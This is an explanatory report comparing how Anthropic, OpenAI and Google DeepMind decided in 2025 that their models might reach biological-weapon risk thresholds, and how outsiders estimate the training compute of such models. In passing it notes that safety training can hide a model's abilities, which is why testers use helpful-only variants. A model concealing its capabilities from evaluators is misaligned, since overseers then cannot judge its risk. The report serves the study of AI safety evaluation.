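# The 2025 biological-risk threshold determinations and the training compute of the models involved

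## The companies' biological-risk thresholds and what it means to reach one

Between May and August 2025, three leading AI developers each released a model that the company said might be able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. All three are based on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and work through problems. Each company added extra safeguards because, in effect, it said it could not rule out that its model could help people make such weapons, though none concluded that its model definitely could.

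Developers make models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in the final training run, and outsiders can often estimate it even when a developer keeps it secret. If the models of summer 2025 all used more than some amount of training compute, and the models that the companies had cleared all used less, that amount might serve as a warning line for later models. Whether it could depends on exactly what the companies had decided under the rules they had written beforehand.

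### Three thresholds

Each company had published a voluntary safety framework listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten theirs, so this section uses the mid-2025 wording. Anthropic's most thorough rewrite was in February 2026, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

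Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May, defines a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix describes the assumed attacker as someone with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic compares what this person could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The main text requires help with deployment as well as with creating or obtaining weapons, but the appendix says "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so under its wording help with a single step would be enough. Anthropic calls the appendix the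 full version, but its May 2025 reports use both wordings.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at High capability. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what a person would have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The framework also has a higher level, Critical, for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole production of a threat without human intervention.

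Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February, contains a series of "critical capability levels". The one relevant to biological risk is CBRN uplift 1. A model reaches this level if it can significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses), making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold, a score on its early-warning tests indicating that a model may reach CBRN uplift 1 before the next round of testing.

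| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A low-resourced actor |
| Help with what | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Dual-use scientific protocols |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful", and enough to enable the person | "Significantly", with a substantial rise in the ability to cause mass casualties |
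| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No use of generative AI |

These thresholds are similar, but they differ enough that a model could in principle cross one company's and stay below another's. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the person a model might help by their training, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. Only Google DeepMind includes the scale of the harm in the threshold, though OpenAI defines severe harm elsewhere in its framework as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

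The companies' baselines differ less than their dates suggest. Anthropic (2023) explained in the first version of its policy that it measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so that it could not use a competitor's dangerous model to excuse its own. All three companies therefore compare a new model with something close to a search engine and a textbook. They keep that comparison fixed, so help that earlier chatbots already gave still counts. A model can reach the threshold with a small improvement over its predecessor if the predecessor was already close. A fixed baseline suits a comparison of models across several years, but Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

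None of the definitions contains a number. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and the same objection applies to "significantly" in the other two. Anthropic admits it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It uses a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and it treats that list as sensitive. This is reasonable for a document about weapons, but it leaves outsiders unable to check a decision against the list.

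The companies also changed the wording of their thresholds over time, so two models from the same company, a year apart, may have been judged against different criteria. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, and the category included nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind (2024) began with a level that covered only biology and concerned non-experts and known agents. By November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defined CBRN uplift 1 as uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale.

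### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Companies cannot run an experiment in which novices try to build a weapon, so they test parts of the task, or harmless substitutes for it, and draw conclusions from the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 divides these tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails it lacks something the dangerous ability would require. A rule-in evaluation can show that a model is above the threshold if the model performs consistently on tasks close to the real one. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually require trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

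Anthropic's long virology tasks have two cutoff scores. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and has to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. A score below 50% rules out the danger as far as this test goes, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for more evaluation.

If a model scores 65%, the company can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It cannot yet argue that the model is dangerous either, because a real attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill, and correct advice on every step the test did not cover. A rule-out test works if any model that could do the whole job could also pass the test. Failing then shows that the model cannot do the job, but passing does not show that it can. A rule-in test works only if any model that passes could do the whole job, and such a test is very difficult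 to devise. Google DeepMind makes the same point about its multiple-choice questions, which it describes as covering knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

No single score decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers use the zones to decide where to look harder, and people then weigh all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, both in the middle zone, and Anthropic judged it below CBRN-3 based on the other evidence. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the rule-in mark, and 0.72 on the other, but Anthropic did not find that it had crossed the threshold.

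### Deciding without a finding

Anthropic had decided in advance that if it could not show that a model was well short of the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, the ASL-2 standard, the company had to map the likely attackers and their routes, and produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the relevant skills. It also had to try seriously to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without refusal training, since an attacker might trick the model or steal it. Finally, it had to forecast informally how far the results would improve before the next full round of tests. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a possibly long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule the risk out to its satisfaction.

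In a precautionary determination, a company applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Under its own rule, Anthropic has to rule out CBRN-3 both for the model as it is and for the model as someone might improve it over the following months with widely available techniques. A model can therefore fail the requirement while still below CBRN-3, so the determination should tend to come before the model is dangerous.

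OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers the results together with all other evidence. According to OpenAI, the group may find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. None of these outcomes covers a model whose status is still uncertain after that research, though OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework called for an assessment and a response plan once a model reached the alert threshold. By November, Google DeepMind had a formal label for uncertain cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (the critical capability level), and applied safeguards to any model that received it.

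Companies can also reverse precautionary determinations. Google DeepMind reported in that November document that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It said it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the level itself, but that later analysis confirmed it had not. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reserved the right to return Claude Opus 4 to the older safeguards if further testing cleared the model.

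Because the safeguards are burdensome, determining that a model has reached a threshold is a decision as well as a measurement. Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses separate classifier models to monitor Claude Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of biological content. Anthropic expected this to add a moderate amount of computation and to stop some legitimate requests. The standard also requires security meant to keep criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which Anthropic thought would occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. A company that cannot meet the standard may have to withdraw the model or pause the training of comparable ones. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company may delay the release of a High model, restrict who can use it or disable some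 features. Google DeepMind requires a corporate body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards suffice, before general release.

Each company decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide; at OpenAI, the leadership decides on the advisory group's recommendation. Because the company pays for the safeguards, these people have a reason to find a model below the threshold when safeguards are expensive, and less reason when the safeguards already exist. There is some sign in 2025 that existing safeguards made caution easier. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged to be below CBRN-3, Anthropic resolved to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had found the protection necessary, partly to gain practice. OpenAI announced in June that it expected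 coming models to reach High, and it was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it placed below High. The timing of a determination therefore reflects the state of a company's tests and preparations as well as the model's ability.

### Where compute entered the frameworks

All three companies defined their biological thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help, not by an amount of compute. A model that could give that much help after very little training would still meet the threshold. The companies used compute mainly to decide when to test.

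The unit was "effective compute", which combines raw operations with improvements in method. Anthropic defines it by results: if a new model improves on relevant tasks as much as the old one would have done with K times its training compute, effective compute has risen by a factor of K. Roughly, then, twice the operations and twice the algorithmic efficiency make a fourfold increase. The triggers differed by company:

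- OpenAI, in its framework of December 2023, undertook to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.
- Google DeepMind, in May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
- Anthropic, in the policy in force in May 2025, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

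By then only Anthropic still gave a multiple. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, and OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. In its February 2025 text, Google DeepMind mentions only testing its most powerful models regularly.

These multiples are ratios to the last model tested and are hard to convert into FLOP. According to Anthropic's policy, raw training compute grew 4.2-fold a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and better algorithms gave a further 2.8-fold gain a year. Multiplied together, those rates give almost twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. At that pace, a developer would reach Anthropic's fourfold trigger in about seven months, while the actual number of operations would have grown only a little more than twofold. The calculation excludes improvements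 made after pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), which Anthropic counted in calendar months because it had no metric for them.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer measured in compute, so that a model that had passed its tests would have to be scaled up sixfold before it reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was unclear how much scaling would bring a significant risk of catastrophe. A year later, in a review of its own compliance, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

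## How the training compute of undisclosed models is estimated

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the training compute of their leading models secret, so comparisons between the models of summer 2025 and their predecessors depend on outsiders' estimates. Many of these come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a public database of AI models and lists those it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Outsiders can estimate compute from the size of a model and its training data, the chips used and how long they ran, the money spent, or the finished model's test scores. The evidence gets weaker roughly in that order, and for most closed models only the weaker kinds are available.

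### Parameters and data

One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers use for decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. It counts operations the same at any precision, so an operation on a coarsely rounded number counts as much as one on a more precise number.

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

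training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is small as long as the model's internal width is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B is the standard example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) discloses every input to the rule. Meta pre-trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. The computation that the rule leaves out is small because the model's width is 16,384 and it processed sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of its training.

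Many other models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the rule uses the number of parameters active for each token.

Outsiders usually know neither the parameter count of a closed model nor the number of tokens it was trained on. Two methods from 2026 estimate the parameter count from a model's answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model has to store such facts because it cannot work them out by reasoning, so the number of correct answers indicates its size. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models, and the estimates have a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in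 Wonderland*, and derives lower bounds on the parameter counts of 21 closed models.

These methods provide little of the information needed to estimate training FLOP. Li's test tracks total parameters better than active ones, and neither method gives the number of training tokens. Refusals also distort Li's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often.

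### Chips and running time

Someone who knows the hardware can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend a lot of time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

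Llama 3.1 405B shows how well this method can work. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second during the main stage of training. According to NVIDIA, the H100's theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so Meta achieved about 40% utilisation. At that rate, the model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training would take about 67 days without interruption. An outsider who knew the chips and the 67 days, but had to guess a utilisation between 30% and 50%, would estimate 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within about a quarter of the correct figure.

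Developers seldom disclose how many chips they used or how long training ran. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The compute estimate therefore varies more than fourfold, even before accounting for uncertainty about utilisation.

### Converting a reported cost

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic judged to be below CBRN-3 in early 2025, the best public evidence of training compute is Anthropic's remark about the training cost. The newsletter One Useful Thing had grouped the model with a new generation of much larger models. Anthropic then told the newsletter's author that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Willison (2025) reproduced the correction on 2 March.

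From Anthropic's comments, Epoch AI estimates that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with 3.4 × 10^25 as the central figure. The conversion divides the cost by the hourly price of a chip, turns the resulting chip-hours into seconds, and then proceeds as with known hardware. Epoch AI's list gives only the result, but its assumptions elsewhere come very close to reproducing it. For OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI used a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $80 million, the calculation runs as follows:

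| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $30 million | $80 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $3 | $1.50 |
| Chip-hours (cost ÷ price) | 10 million | 53 million |
| Chip-seconds (× 3,600) | 3.6 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^11 |
| Peak operations per second | 9.89 × 10^14 | 9.89 × 10^14 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Three assumptions combine to produce most of the tenfold range. The imprecise cost figure contributes a factor of 2.7, the chip price a factor of 2 and utilisation a factor of 1.7, which multiply to about nine. The central estimate is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

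The table leaves out some sources of uncertainty. The calculation assumes H100s and 16-bit numbers, and another chip would give a different number of operations per dollar. The H100 also runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so the same money could have bought twice the operations, although Anthropic's denial that this was a 10^26 model caps the estimate. It's also unclear what Anthropic meant by the cost of training. The final run was smaller than the table suggests if the sum included preliminary experiments, but the total was larger if Anthropic started from an existing model and left out its cost. On this evidence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have taken anywhere from less than a third to more than twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

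### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses nothing useful about size, hardware or cost, Epoch AI turns to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Within a family of similar models, more compute brings higher scores, so a score gives some indication of the compute behind it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), both for models with known compute and for those under investigation.
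2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, relating score to compute, using only models that are at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family.
3. Read each curve backwards: find the compute at which it reaches the score of the model under investigation.
4. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

A sigmoid suits the data because scores start near the level of guessing, rise with compute, and flatten near the maximum. In a common form, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x is the logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint of the climb and k is its steepness. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that sigmoids predicted aggregate scores across a tenfold step in compute with a mean error of 6 percentage points. Estimating compute from a score is less precise near the top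 of the curve, where it is almost flat. At a score of 90%, an error of a few points shifts the estimated logarithm of compute nearly three times as far as it would at 50%. Taking the median estimate across benchmarks reduces the effect of any one benchmark on which the model scores near the maximum.

Epoch AI checked the procedure with a leave-one-out test, in which it hid one model's compute, fitted the curves to the other models, and compared the estimate with the true value. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10^24, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 against a true 1.0 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose true compute was 3.8 × 10^25, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 when Epoch AI hid that model alone and 4.6 × 10^25 when it hid the whole family. The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

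I would not put much weight on the 2.2 for the largest closed models.

The list includes only seven such comparisons. The estimate was too high in five of them, and none involves a model above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is about half what the low end of its own chip estimate implies at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This agreement is weak evidence, however, because an estimate can easily fall within a tenfold range.

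The method also becomes less accurate as developers find better architectures, data and training methods. Newer models score higher for the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. Li found that scores on the hardest part of GPQA rose by about two percentage points a month among open models of the same size. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the result would probably have been too high.

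The benchmark method also works poorly for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Their scores reflect inference compute as well as training compute, and a curve fitted to ordinary models cannot separate the two. Epoch AI therefore gives no specific figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but says they probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, judging from the likely strength of the models they were built on and the chips their developers had. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which prompted the 2025 decisions, can all reason at length, so the method is unsuitable for them too.

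### The circularity problem

Even a precise benchmark-based estimate can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability. Suppose two closed models answer 50% and 70% of a set of graduate-level science questions. The method assigns more compute to the model with the higher score. If biologists then find that this model also gives better advice on virology, a chart of the two models will show dangerous knowledge rising with training compute. But the compute estimates are derived from the science scores, so the chart shows only that the model better at science is also better at virology, which is to be expected.

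Epoch AI warns about this circularity in its documentation and tells users to exclude benchmark-based estimates from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute. Users can identify these estimates with the database's field for estimation method, but that field alone may not reveal every use of performance to judge compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5.

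Estimates based on disclosed parameters, hardware or cost avoid the problem. The training compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spans a tenfold range, is therefore better evidence about a compute threshold than a narrower estimate based on test scores would be.

### How much confidence the figures deserve

Epoch AI labels each estimate on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is high-precision because Meta published the model's parameter count and the amount of training data. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for models whose compute was inferred from benchmark scores are low-precision. The speculative group includes the models for which Epoch AI gives no number, as well as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it placed on the list mainly by comparing them with other models.

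In its main database, Epoch AI uses different labels and gives each a 90% interval. "Confident" records are described as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" records within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" records within a factor of 30. The interval for a Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A record still counts as Confident if only the utilisation figure is missing, but it usually counts as Speculative if the run's duration and hardware are both largely guesswork. The database labels don't always match those in the list. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate in its documentation, but marks it as low-precision in the list. This may be partly because a database label reflects whichever is most uncertain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so it can understate how well Epoch AI knows the compute.

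Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the individual estimates. If an analyst assumes the wrong chip price for two models that a company trained on similar hardware, the error cancels in the ratio. Errors don't cancel this way when the estimates come from different kinds of evidence, as they usually do for models from different companies.

Epoch AI has kept adding to the database, which now covers more than 3,700 models and was last updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The list has the same figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as those given above, but parts of it are old. For example, it still lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as in training. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a June 2024 revision of the section on estimating compute and no later change of method. Its last entry is from July 2025. A copy of the database that DataHub dates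 to March 2026 has a separate column for post-training compute, which matters more for recent models than for older ones.

### What to include in the count

Two people with complete records of a model's development could still disagree about its training compute if they counted different operations. Defining training compute as the operations in the final training run, including both pre-training and post-training, resolves most of this ambiguity, but not all published figures follow that definition.

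Under this definition, the total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's main figure covers pre-training and any base model used as a component, and a separate column lists fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Developers also differ in which training stages they count. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, includes supervised fine-tuning in its estimate but not reinforcement learning, and notes that the stages counted for the other models in its comparison differ.

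Omitting post-training compute used to have little effect on the estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. It also cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months. The rule of six also undercounts reasoning training, because it leaves out the compute the model uses to generate its attempts before learning from them, which is about two operations per parameter for each token.

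When a larger "teacher" model generates training data for a smaller one, estimators must decide whether to count the teacher's compute. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. The 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and adding the teacher's compute would raise the total more than fiftyfold. The final-run definition excludes the teacher's compute, even though a small model can inherit abilities that its own compute would not have produced. Amodei said that Anthropic did not train Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the help of any larger or more expensive model, but developers rarely give such assurances.

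The definition also excludes discarded experiments, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and it uses roughly $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5. Developers use experiments to find methods that make each operation in later training more productive.

Inference compute is used after training, so training compute figures exclude it, but it affects test results. The same model can do better on a difficult task when it has longer to reason, makes several attempts or uses tools. Two developers could therefore test models with identical training compute and reach different conclusions because one allowed its model more computation per answer.

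## Models judged below the thresholds up to April 2025

An amount of training compute could mark where the danger begins only if the models that the companies had cleared used less than that amount. The cleared models therefore matter as much to the comparison as those behind the decisions of summer 2025. The evidence for clearing models weakened over time. Early models did badly on most tests, but by April 2025 the newest ones matched or beat human experts on several, and few tests could still show that a model was safe.

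### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before it had a safety framework, and tested the model's biological risk afterwards. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes OpenAI's experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

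With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The differences were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of overall accuracy, which needs no correction, would have been significant. With about 25 people in each arm, the experiment could detect only very large effects.

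The students' result matters more here, because OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but it is also less reliable. The experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, trained without refusals, while the students used the public version and met refusals in about a tenth of their conversations. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, and neither group's GPT-4 could browse the web or use other tools. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results. The experiment was research towards a warning system and did not lead to a formal determination, so GPT-4 is only loosely part of the comparison group.

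Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, as it did every model before Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the model did not reach even the most cautious of Anthropic's biological warning levels.

OpenAI's older framework had four ratings: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, Low for biological threats after testing how much it helped experts and novices answer relevant questions. The framework allowed OpenAI to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, so the release of o1, its first full reasoning model, implies a rating of Medium at most. This is a loose upper limit on o1's abilities, because safety training can hide what a model is able to do.

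### February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deep research

Anthropic had much more evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran two controlled trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with the model's help. In one trial the model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Some outside experts who questioned the model thought it made too many critical errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others noted that it had improved markedly at parts of the process.

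Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approached or exceeded human performance on several automated tests of biological knowledge and skills, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the failed plans and the experts' judgements.

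OpenAI reached a similar position in the same week. Deep research is an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a report, using an early version of the reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the agent Medium for CBRN risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have meant a rating of High. Outside experts who saw the results and briefly used the model thought that it would not fully enable an average novice. A model could fall short of that standard and still help novices a good deal.

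### The Virology Capabilities Test

By then, models were outscoring specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the test to measure how well AI systems can find faults in complex laboratory procedures, and tried to make the answers impossible to look up. Many questions combine text and images, and they often require tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg cite this figure to show how hard the test is.

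OpenAI used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio in a format with a single correct option. The human average in this format is 40%, which can't be compared directly with human averages from other formats. GPT-4o scored about 41% in OpenAI's format. OpenAI reports 55% for the released version of deep research and 62% for a version without the final safety training.

The test results could therefore no longer rule out danger from any of these models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, already scored just above the human average, and every later model in OpenAI's comparison also scored above that average. But scoring above the average did not prove that a model was dangerous either. A multiple-choice question states the problem and lists possible answers, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately to the model and carry out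 the remedy by hand. Ho and Berg call high scores on such tests "highly ambiguous", though they give this test more weight than the other common biology tests because it is difficult and focuses on tacit knowledge.

A test is usually called saturated when models score so close to perfect that it no longer distinguishes between them. By that definition, the Virology Capabilities Test was not saturated in June 2025, and Ho and Berg name it as the exception among the three tests that developers used most. The biology part of WMDP, a published set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, is a better example of saturation. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both scored 86% on it, and deep research scored 90%. But a test stops being useful for ruling out danger much earlier, once models reach the human level that served as the cutoff.

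Developers needed tests that models still failed. OpenAI had one, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols that it had rewritten so that the model had to explain the fix in its own words. The deep research model scored 28%, compared with a median of 42% for nineteen scientists with doctorates and 54% for their consensus answers.

### GPT-4.5's rating

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two days after publishing the deep research card. It was the company's largest model to date, and its size makes it the most important model in the comparison group. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the model Medium for CBRN risk, and the scorecard in the web summary, *GPT-4.5 system card*, shows the same rating. As with deep research, the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but OpenAI considered the added risk limited because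 experts already know a great deal.

OpenAI had built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pre-training, and the model did not reason at length before answering. Its scores can be set beside those of the released version of deep research with browsing:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, one correct option | 56% | 55% | 40% (average) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 72% | 72% | 80% (expert consensus) |
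| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 85% | 90% | None given |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on laboratory protocols | 29% | Above 38.4% | 38.4% (experts) |
| Faulty protocols, open answers | 18% | 28% | 42% (median expert) |

GPT-4.5 matched deep research on two of the multiple-choice tests but scored well below it on questions that required the model to produce its own answer. This is probably because pre-training on more text gives a model more facts to recognise, while reasoning training helps it work out what went wrong in an unfamiliar case. On long questions about the five stages of creating a threat, a version of GPT-4.5 without the final safety training scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. The comparable version of deep research scored above 20% on all five.

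According to OpenAI, GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests the company ran under its framework. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini, a small reasoning model, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is under a sixth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. But o3-mini scored above the experts on BioLP-Bench, while GPT-4.5 scored nine points below them. Part of the difference comes from inference compute, because o3-mini works through a problem before answering.

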